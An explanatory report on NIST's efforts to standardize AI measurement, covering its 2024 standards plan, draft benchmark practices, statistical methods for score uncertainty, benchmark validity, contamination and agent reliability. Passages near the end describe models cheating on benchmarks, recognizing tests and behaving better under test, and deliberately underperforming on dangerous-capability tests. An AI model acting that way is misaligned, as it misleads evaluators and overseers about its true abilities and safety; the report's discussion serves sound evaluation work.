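# Standard methods and metrics for measuring AI capabilities and risks

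## What did NIST ask for in 2024, and what does it mean to measure an AI system?

Measuring an AI system means running it under stated conditions and expressing the results as a number or a verdict such as pass or fail. Developers publish such numbers when they release a model, buyers use them to compare products, and governments use them to judge whether a system is dangerous. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency responsible for measurement and technical standards, has done this kind of work since the late 1960s, when it began testing automated fingerprint identification. By 2021 it had run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, according to its workshop draft *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021). Most measured a system's accuracy and how well that accuracy held up under noise or with unfamiliar data.

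In July 2024, NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5) listed the measurement of AI among the subjects that urgently need international standards. In a paragraph of section 4.1 headed "Measurement methods and metrics", NIST asked for shared practices for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), its collective name for ways of checking an AI system. NIST said these practices would allow more rigorous discussion of what AI systems can do, where they fail and what risks they bring. They would also supply the metrics that other standards need before anyone can define an effective safeguard. In the same paragraph, NIST named the parts of the subject that it thought might need more research first.

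### Standards, tiers and criteria

The plan concerns documentary standards. A documentary standard is a consensus document, approved by a recognized body, that sets out rules or guidelines for common use. NIST took this definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). People who work in measurement also use "standard" for physical objects, such as reference weights, and for reference materials and data. A documentary standard for an AI test would describe how to run the test, how to count the results and what to report. In the United States, private-sector bodies lead most standards writing and the government is one participant among many, so NIST could ask for a standard but could not issue one on its own. Adoption is usually voluntary, but regulators can refer to a standard, and countries with different laws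 can refer to the same one.

NIST sorted its topics by four criteria:

- how far experts and stakeholders had identified a well-defined, widely recognized need for an international standard;
- how much worldwide involvement would improve the standard's speed, quality, relevance or adoption;
- how much more useful the standard would be if it came soon, for instance because other standards would build on it;
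- whether the underlying science existed, or could be strengthened enough, to support a technically robust text.

NIST applied these qualitatively, with no scores or cutoffs, and said the field still needed to think about how to rigorously judge a topic's readiness.

In 2024, NIST sorted topics for AI standards into three tiers. The first, "urgently needed and ready for standardization", has eight topics, including terminology, security and privacy, incident response, and measurement. Topics in the second tier need more scientific work or maturity. Those in the third, such as explaining how an AI system reaches its outputs, need significant foundational work.

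A topic could enter the top tier if the science gave a strong basis for a standard on at least one of its sub-topics, so being in that tier did not mean the whole topic was ready for standards. NIST wrote that the less mature sub-topics would fit well in the second tier, and that it had left them under the top heading only "for ease of elaboration". Measurement is a clear example of a topic with both more and less mature sub-topics.

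| Part of the subject | NIST's placing in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cross-cutting methods, such as showing construct validity (that a test measures what its makers claim) | Top tier, strong basis for a standard |
| Tests for bias and fairness | Top tier, strong basis for a standard |
| Protocols for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave | Top tier, but marked for accelerated study |
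| Protocols for evaluating effects on people in realistic settings | Top tier, but marked for accelerated study |
| Measuring how effective and robust risk mitigations are | Top tier, but marked for accelerated study |
| Finding the most effective tests for some risks, such as those to safety or to information integrity | Top tier, but marked for accelerated study |
| Shared test datasets | Second tier |
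| Conformity assessment (checking that a product or organization meets a standard) | Second tier |

Of the two ready items, showing construct validity is a way of arguing for a test of almost anything, so a standard could require the argument without settling which tests are best. The other item, bias, is a particular risk that NIST had already done a good deal of work on. It had measured how the performance of face recognition algorithms differs between demographic groups and published guidance on identifying and managing bias. Even so, in the 2021 draft NIST described bias as hard to measure, because people use the word so broadly and bias can arise in so many ways. It made much the same complaint about safety, which has "many different meanings and uses". Three years later it counted bias tests as ready but still wanted more study of safety tests.

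"Ready" also meant only that experts had enough to start writing from, not that they had already agreed on a method. Of the two works that NIST cited as a platform for measurement standards in general, NIST AI 200-2 had not yet been published, and the other was an ISO/IEC project without a finished text.

Datasets and conformity assessment are a tier lower because other work has to come first. People need to agree on what to test and how before they can settle on a standard set of test questions, and a standard practice has to exist before anyone can certify that a company followed it. NIST mentioned one case where conformity assessment was already progressing, for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages its AI work. An assessor can check a management system by looking at what the organization does, without an agreed measure of how its AI behaves.

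### Why other standards wait for this one

That exception reflects a wider division between standards that prescribe a process and performance-based standards, which specify a result but not how to reach it. A standards body that wanted to stop customer-service chatbots from revealing one customer's data to another could write either kind.

Written as a process, the requirement is that, before release, people from outside the product team shall spend ten working days trying to extract other customers' data. The developer shall record what they find and the changes it made in response.

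*As a performance requirement:* Under test T, the chatbot shall reveal another customer's data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts.

An auditor can check the first rule from records, but a developer could follow it and still release a chatbot that leaks, because the rule doesn't cover how the finished chatbot behaves. The second rule covers that behavior directly and lets the developer choose how to comply, whether by better training, by filters or by keeping customer records out of the chatbot's reach. But it is useless until somebody defines test T, including who makes the attempts, how skilled they are, whether they may use software that tries thousands of phrasings, and whether half a phone number counts as a leak.

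Testers also have to decide how many attempts are enough. A chatbot that leaks once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of getting through 1,000 attempts without a leak. Testers need roughly 3,000 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble those of real attackers, but real attackers learn from their failures. These difficulties may be part of why NIST held red-teaming protocols back for more study.

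Where metrics are missing, a standard can require a developer to look for risks and respond to them, but it cannot specify what result counts as safe enough. NIST therefore called process-oriented frameworks, such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, especially important while the metrics for performance-based standards do not exist. It also warned that a standard written before the science is ready may turn out "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". A badly chosen test T could do harm, since developers would tune their chatbots to pass it and customers would take the pass as proof of safety.

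In car safety, where the measuring tools exist, US government researchers put crash test dummies in cars, run the cars into walls and measure what happens to the dummies. They then publish the data and prescribe national standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, contrasts this practice with the largely voluntary testing of AI models. The comparison is limited because a dummy stands in for a human body, which changes little from decade to decade, while AI systems and their uses keep changing.

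### What makes a number a measurement

Four terms recur throughout this subject, and a thermometer illustrates them. Suppose a nurse takes a patient's temperature under the tongue and reads 36.2 °C. The *construct* is the quality the nurse wants to know about, here the temperature inside the patient's body, and the reading is only evidence of it. *Uncertainty* is the range around the reading in which the true value plausibly lies, perhaps a tenth of a degree either way for a good instrument. *Reproducibility* is whether a second nurse, following the same procedure with another thermometer, gets the same result within that range. *Validity* is how well the reading reflects the construct.

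Now suppose the patient has a fever but has just drunk a glass of iced water. Both nurses read 36.2 °C, so the result is reproducible but wrong. The procedure needs to change so that everyone waits a while after a cold drink before taking the temperature. A third nurse or a more precise thermometer would not correct the error.

An AI test can go wrong in the same way. For example, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) might contain 500 school mathematics word problems, with a program that compares each final answer with a key. The construct is mathematical reasoning. A model that gets 400 right scores 80%. If the 500 problems are a random draw from a much larger stock of similar ones, the model's success rate on the whole stock plausibly lies between about 76.5% and 83.5%. That range covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A second team can reproduce the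 score only if it knows how the first team worded its instructions, whether the model could use a calculator and how many tries it had.

If the model's training data had included the problems and their answers, the model could recall the answers without working anything out. Every team that repeated the test would get about 80% again, but the score would still be poor evidence of reasoning.

AI tests measure things that are less clearly defined than body temperature. Experts can reasonably disagree about what counts as mathematical reasoning, and even more about what counts as safety. NIST wrote in 2021 that it did not believe anyone could develop a single meaningful metric for all of AI, because there are so many kinds of system, setting and property. Its stated approach was to start with the property, choose a metric and a measurement method for it, examine the strengths and limits of both,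 and only then apply them to real systems and publish the results with the data.

Agreeing on a method does not make its results accurate. If all the nurses in a country agreed to take temperatures straight after patients had cold drinks, their agreement would not improve the readings. But if only one laboratory uses a sound test, nobody can compare its results with anyone else's. A documentary standard brings about agreement, while research has to establish whether a result can be repeated and whether it means what is claimed. Most of the sub-topics that NIST listed as unready were ones where that research had not gone far enough.

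### The names a reader will meet

The plan has changed very little since 2024, although the institutions and vocabulary around it have changed a good deal. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, called for the plan, and President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). NIST was due to report to the president on progress within 180 days of publishing the plan, a deadline that fell within days of the revocation. NIST still reissued the plan in April 2025, with changes that *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) describes as minor editorial updates.

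NIST's center for testing advanced AI has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that the center would stay inside NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. By 12 October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

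The last change of name followed a change in the government's word for the technology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order applies the new term to whatever existing US law defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. This definition would include a spam filter, and is far wider than the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a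 legal definition for Congress.

By the next day NIST had retitled its main AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. Other agencies have been less consistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on State Department and Energy Department pages in December. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and agency documents keep the old wording, so the 2024 plan still refers to AI. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, noted that problems could arise if federal terms diverge from those in international standards and state laws. Terminology was the first topic on NIST's list of urgent needs in 2024, because many other standards, policies and regulations depend on shared terms.

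## How is a benchmark score turned into a measurement that others can repeat?

In January 2026 NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers automated benchmarks, a common kind of AI test in which software runs the tasks and grades the answers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's accompanying announcement, describes consistent ways of making results valid, transparent and reproducible as "only beginning to emerge". The practices are voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. Two of the nine practices cover deciding what to measure, four cover running the test, and three cover analyzing and reporting the results.

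### Deciding what to measure

An evaluator first writes down what the test is meant to measure (the construct) and how the result will be used. A company choosing a model for its help desk wants to know how well the model usually performs, while someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack wants to know the most it can do when a skilled person uses it. One run of one benchmark is unlikely to measure both.

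The evaluator then picks a benchmark. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST wants a record of what each benchmark measures and whether it measures the construct itself or a proxy. Automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, checkable and stable over time. They work less well for subjective tasks and for tasks that people and models do together.

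Evaluators who skip this step may run a test perfectly and still miss the problem they were worried about. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) gives an example. The alliance, a US civil rights organization, tested several language models on recommending homes to buyers and looked for racial steering, which means directing buyers of different races to different neighborhoods. It concluded that no existing benchmark was designed to detect this kind of discrimination, so a model could do well on all of them and still steer buyers by race.

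### Fixing the test conditions

Next the evaluator sets the protocol for running the test. It covers the prompts, the number of tries, how much reasoning the model may do, and the scaffold. The scaffold is the software around the model, which provides its tools and memory and limits its steps or cost.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the setup can matter. This reasoning test consists of small interactive environments, like simple video games, whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, in a run that ARC Prize verified. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% in the standard setup. The writer Zvi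 Mowshowitz quoted both of ARC Prize's figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Even the ranking of models depends on the setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). That is higher than the 70.3% GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the standard setup, but lower than the 100% it scored in the adapted one. The 100% is good evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with suitable software around it. The 70.3% is better for measuring how far models improved between March and November, provided that the standard setup stayed the same. A reader who sees only "100% on ARC-AGI-3" can't tell which setup was used, and so doesn't know what the score measures or how to repeat the test.

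NIST's design principles for a protocol include comparability between models, resemblance to real use, cost control and getting the best performance out of a model. These conflict, since a prompt that suits one model may keep another from performing at its best. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. It recommends grading all models the same way but allowing their prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each can do. Evaluators who adjust prompts need separate practice questions. Otherwise they will partly fit the prompts to the test, and the score will overstate how well the model does on new questions.

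Small changes in wording can also affect results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were tested as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The agents often coped with real technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning.

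An evaluator can measure this sensitivity by repeating the benchmark with several prompt templates, but each extra template adds to the cost. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) presents a cheaper method, which treats each template like a test question and estimates the variation from a small number of runs. When the method was applied to repeated attempts at the same tasks, estimates from 5 trials per task closely followed a reference based on 80.

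Smith reported that NIST considers internet access a particularly consequential setting. A model that can search the web may find the benchmark's answers there.

### Running the test and checking for faults

A completed run can contain errors that don't show in the final score. The Princeton researchers found wrong grades in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. An agent that was rightly confident it had solved a task could look overconfident because the answer key was wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified grading, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. Staff at the National Fair Housing Alliance read the raw data by hand and found made-up content and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

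Models can also cheat, for example by finding an unintended route to the right answer. NIST recommends reading run transcripts both when a benchmark is new and when a new model takes it, since the new model may find new ways to cheat. Spot checks can miss rare cases, and people take a long time to read the transcripts of long tasks, so NIST's center has been using AI tools to help.

Many benchmarks use another language model to judge open-ended answers. If the company that provides the judge withdraws it, nobody can run the same test again, however well the first team documented it. The alliance faced this risk in its housing evaluation and asked for written plans for replacing a judge.

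### What the interval around a score covers

NIST asks evaluators to report a confidence interval or standard error with each score. The right interval depends on what they mean by accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), which NIST published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

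A model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Let *p* be its chance of getting a given question right on any one run. Benchmark accuracy is the average of *p* over the *n* questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its average over the whole population. If an evaluator runs each question *k* times, the average score estimates both quantities, but with different amounts of error:

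Error variance for benchmark accuracy = *W* / (*n* × *k*)

Error variance for generalized accuracy = *B* / *n* + *W* / (*n* × *k*)

Here *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is large when the model is inconsistent on individual questions, and *B* is the variance of *p* across questions. More runs reduce the error from *W*, but only more questions reduce the error from *B*.

Suppose model A gets 160 of 200 questions right in a single run. Its score is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points. If A gives the same answers on every run, *W* is zero and its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. Its generalized accuracy still has the ±5.5-point interval, which more runs would not narrow, because A might have scored higher or lower on a different 200 questions.

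Model B takes the same test and gets 168 right, or 84%. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent samples, the 4-point gap has an interval of about ±7.5 points, so B's lead could easily be due to chance. Because both models answered the same questions, comparing their results question by question removes much of the random variation that comes from which questions were on the test.

| | A right | A wrong |
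|---|---|---|
| **B right** | 158 | 10 |
| **B wrong** | 2 | 30 |

To compare A and B question by question, the evaluator scores each question +1 if only B got it right, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 4 points, but its standard error is now 1.7 points and its interval about ±3.4. The interval runs from about 0.6 to 7.4 points, so the gap is distinguishable from zero.

The evidence for B is still fairly thin, because it rests on 12 questions. If each question had been equally likely to favor either model, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. If one answer key was wrong and the true split was 9 to 3, that chance would rise to about 15%, and most statisticians wouldn't count the split as a clear difference.

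### The generalized linear mixed model

Keller and colleagues go further and fit a single statistical model to all the results at once. They use a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. A simple version looks like this:

log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *α*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, *σ*²)

- *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that AI model *j* answers question *i* correctly on one run. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is 0 when the chance is 50%.
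- *α*ⱼ is the ability of AI model *j*.
- *u*ᵢ is how easy question *i* is compared with the average question. A negative value means a harder one.
- *σ* is how widely the questions vary in difficulty.

An AI model with an *α* of 1.39 has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. On a hard question with a *u* of −2, its chance falls to about 35%. To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the chance of success over the whole range of difficulties, weighted by how common each is. With a *σ* of 2, the result is about 70%. This is lower than 80% because hard questions reduce the model's chance of success more than easy ones raise it.

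Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares three ways of estimating generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. All three produced similar scores, but the simple formula gave the widest intervals, averaging over repeated runs gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a lead on a leaderboard may not carry over to new questions of the same kind.

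Evaluators can also use the difficulty estimates to examine the benchmark itself. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the labels may be wrong even for people. A question that nearly every strong model fails is also worth checking for an error in the answer key.

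Variance estimates can distinguish between tests with similar average scores. A set of the models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. An evaluator with money for more testing would therefore do better to write new questions for the table task, whereas repeated runs would help more with the logic task.

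Other researchers have used similar statistical models to compare AI systems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, the top-rated human reviewers were more often factually correct than GPT-5.2. A simple paired test gave borderline evidence for that difference (p = 0.046), and a mixed model gave much stronger evidence (p < 0.001). *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) also includes test conditions in its statistical model, such as whether the AI system could search the web, to estimate their effects separately from the differences between prompts.

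The extra precision depends on additional assumptions. The simple version above assumes that the questions resemble a random draw from the population of interest, that their difficulties follow a bell curve, and that a question which is hard for one AI model is equally hard for the others, apart from differences in ability. That last assumption fails if one developer's training data included some of the questions. The simple version also assumes that success on one question is unrelated to success on another once ability and difficulty are known, which may be false for questions about the same passage. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data. Where the checks fail, the narrower interval overstates the precision, and averaging over repeated runs is safer.

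### Reporting the result

In the draft, NIST also suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each question as well as the total, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. In the example of models A and B, readers who have only the two totals can't narrow the interval from ±7.5 to ±3.4. They need the answers to each question to do that, and those answers could also help them find errors in the answer key.

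NIST also wants claims to be qualified. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so a high score on science questions is weak evidence that a model can do a scientist's job. NIST has said elsewhere that people generalize some results beyond the test setting without justification. It acknowledges in the draft that the interval may also leave out the effect of the prompt and the scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, the change of setup shifted the score by nearly 30 points, far more than the intervals in the example above.

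### The comments and the missing final version

Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. The Princeton researchers praised its structure but objected to its focus on accuracy. NIST treats the number of runs per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They used five runs per task in their own work. Two agents can both succeed 70% of the time, one by always failing the same tasks and the other by failing unpredictably. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second. Under NIST AI 800-3, the agents have the same accuracy but different values of *W*, so NIST already has a statistical tool for telling them apart.

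The National Fair Housing Alliance wrote a letter on behalf of a coalition of 18 organizations, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which described it in a post (EPIC (2026)). The coalition argued that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, and that the draft lacks explicit guidance on civil rights at that stage. It asked NIST to include tests for disparate treatment and disparate impact for systems in fields such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment means that a system responds differently to identical requests from people of different groups, and disparate impact means that its outcomes are worse for one group. The coalition also asked for results broken down by group, monitoring after release, and public funding for new benchmarks in these fields.

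Some of these requests would make parts of the guidance mandatory, which doesn't fit a voluntary document. But a test for disparate treatment would fit the draft easily. An evaluator could send a model pairs of housing inquiries that differ only in the buyer's race and count how often the recommendations change. In 2024, NIST listed bias tests among the subjects ready for standards, so it would be hard to argue that the science is too new.

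The Box Commons, an organization that works on credentials for AI agents, asked in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) how often evaluators should repeat a test, since a score may no longer describe a model after its developer updates it. It also pointed out that insurers and certifiers rely on these results, and that some people who read them don't know what a confidence interval is.

NIST had said it did not plan to publish the feedback, so these comments are public because the commenters posted them. In early December 2026, the list of updates from NIST's AI center showed neither a reply nor a final version of the draft. A final version may appear under a different number. On 24 November the center released a related draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), as SP 2400-801.

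## Which capabilities and risks still lack a sound way of measuring them?

In its 2024 plan, NIST listed methods for showing construct validity among the subjects ready for a standard. NIST's AI center later put construct validity first on a list of open research questions. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman ask how the people who design and run AI tests can establish construct validity, how to interpret test results, and how to measure AI systems in real use.

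The two positions are compatible. Psychologists have worked on validity since the 1950s, so the kinds of evidence that support a test's validity are well known, but nobody has yet gathered much of it for most AI tests.

### Benchmarks that claim more than they measure

*EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of problems in testing language models, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), lists several kinds of evidence for validity. For a benchmark of school mathematics problems, they would answer questions like these:

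- *Content:* Do the problems cover the whole subject, or mostly arithmetic?
- *Convergent and discriminant:* Do models that do well here also do well on other mathematics tests, and is the link with reading tests weaker?
- *Predictive:* Do higher scores go with better mathematical work later on?
- *Ecological:* Do the problems resemble the ones that people actually bring to a model?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark makers deal with such questions. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and screening by a language model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the remaining articles, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

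| What the reviewers found | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The article defined the quality it set out to measure | 78% |
| The article gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53% |
| Some questions came from whatever data was easy to get | 27% |
| All questions came from whatever data was easy to get | 12% |
| At least some questions were a random sample from a defined set | 17% |
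| The article used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no widely accepted definition, so two benchmarks of it may measure different things. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Convenient data can bias a score in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is poor evidence of how the model would handle awkward numbers.

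The review covers what authors wrote about their benchmarks, which is an imperfect guide to the benchmarks' quality. A benchmark may be valid even if its makers never argued that it was, and an article's argument for validity may be weak. Coding the articles also took some judgment. When two reviewers independently read 46 of them, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at one of these conferences, and everything since 2024. It is still the best evidence available that authors often don't argue for their benchmarks' validity, and the gaps in the table are too large for disagreements between reviewers to explain.

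Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the quality they want to measure, keep unrelated difficulties out of the test, choose representative questions and explain any reuse of older data. They should also prepare for leaks, use statistics to compare models, study the errors that models make, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity.

The team tried this checklist on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. It judged the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics but wanted more support for claims about logical reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model can get one wrong even if its reasoning is sound. The team suggested measuring the demand for reading and for logic separately, and letting models answer with an expression for the scoring program to evaluate. Such changes take little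 work, but finding out whether a high score predicts anything outside the test would take much more. Keller and colleagues also list that as an open question.

### Leaked questions and recognized tests

A valid benchmark can stop working once its questions become public. People copy the questions into websites and papers, which developers then collect as training data. This is called contamination, and it can happen even when developers act in good faith.

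A model that can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem will score about 68% on a 500-question benchmark if a fifth of the questions have leaked and it recalls all of those answers. The usual 95% interval around that score is roughly ±4 points, so it would exclude the true figure of 60%.

A tester can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Bean and colleagues cite such an experiment on GSM8K, in which scores dropped significantly on new problems, and they consider contamination the likely cause. The difficulty has to match closely, because harder questions could produce the same drop. Benchmark makers can also put a unique string of characters, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. This fails if someone copies the questions without the string.

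Besides leaks, popular benchmarks have the problem that developers try many training methods and keep the ones that raise the score. Over time, their models come to suit the benchmark even if none has seen its questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell of the AI data company Scale makes a similar complaint about widely distributed tests.

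In response, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. Organizations give NIST datasets that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data and publishes the scores. In the program's road map, NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party. Participation is voluntary.

The program is small so far. It began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. All three tests ask models to interpret images, as NIST's *AITE Overview* describes:

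| Subject | Trials | How NIST scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Average squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events | 3,000 | A cost that combines missed events and false alarms |

NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests, but for now it warns in its *FAQs* that readers should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks. Keeping test data secret protects a score from leaks, but a score on genome images still doesn't show how well a system would do on anything else.

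Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outside researchers discovered wrong grades in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, because they could examine its tasks and answers. They can't do this with AITE's data, which NIST protects as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty, but outsiders would also need the individual results to compare two models question by question.

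A test owner could reduce this drawback by publishing a few sample questions, letting independent experts inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and releasing old questions when new ones replace them. NIST is also working with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, on ways to run evaluations while protecting the material of both developers and data owners. Some secrecy is probably justified for a test that people use to compare products or judge dangers, but the case for it is weaker if nobody outside the organization running the test can ever check it.

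Keeping test questions secret doesn't help when a model recognizes that it is being tested. An obviously invented company or a password left in a convenient place can reveal that a task is a test, and models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like one. This matters most for tests of behavior, because a model that refuses a harmful request in a test may comply in ordinary use. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

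Testers can look for this effect by writing two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one as close as possible to real use. If the model behaves differently, the artificial version is a poor guide to real use. If it behaves the same way in both, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognized both as tests. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for signs of recognition, but a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Keller and colleagues ask when a model's reasoning and internal activity can give more reliable measurements than its outputs alone, and how well tests before release predict what happens afterward. Until someone answers the second question, good behavior in a safety test is weaker evidence than a correct answer in a mathematics test, because a model can't fake knowing the answer.

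### Agents that succeed on average

If each attempt is independent, an agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts will succeed five times in a row only 33% of the time (0.8^5). For a 95% chance of five successes in a row, it would need to succeed on about 99% of attempts.

If an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.97% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. Someone worried about misuse may care most about the 99.97%, because an attacker can often keep trying. A company that lets an agent issue refunds cares more about the 33%, because it needs the agent to succeed every time. The usual benchmark score is the 80%, which doesn't directly measure either.

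This result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. An agent that always fails the same fifth of its tasks also averages 80%, but it will succeed five times in a row on 80% of its tasks.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues proposed 12 reliability metrics in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the research behind Princeton University's comment to NIST. They grouped the metrics under four headings, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as several properties.

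| Property | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with technical faults, changes in its environment and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how much harm results |

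Measuring an agent's predictability requires more than one metric. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is well calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate. But its reports don't help a person decide which tasks to check, because they are the same for successes and failures. A separate metric, discrimination, measures whether confidence is higher on the tasks the agent gets right.

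To assess safety, the researchers had a language model read complete records of the agents' actions and flag broken rules. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. A simple success rate would count these the same as any other failure, although a wrong refund is usually worse than an answer in the wrong format.

The study covered models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily, while an overall score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. The models are also at least a year old, and agents have improved a lot since, so the study is poor evidence of how reliable current agents are. It does show that accuracy can improve without much gain in reliability, which is enough reason to measure the two separately.

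The researchers ran each task five times, which is enough to identify an agent that often gives different results but not to show that an agent is highly reliable on a particular task. An agent with a true success rate of only 55% still has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all five runs. Five runs are also far too few to find a disastrous error that occurs once in a thousand attempts.

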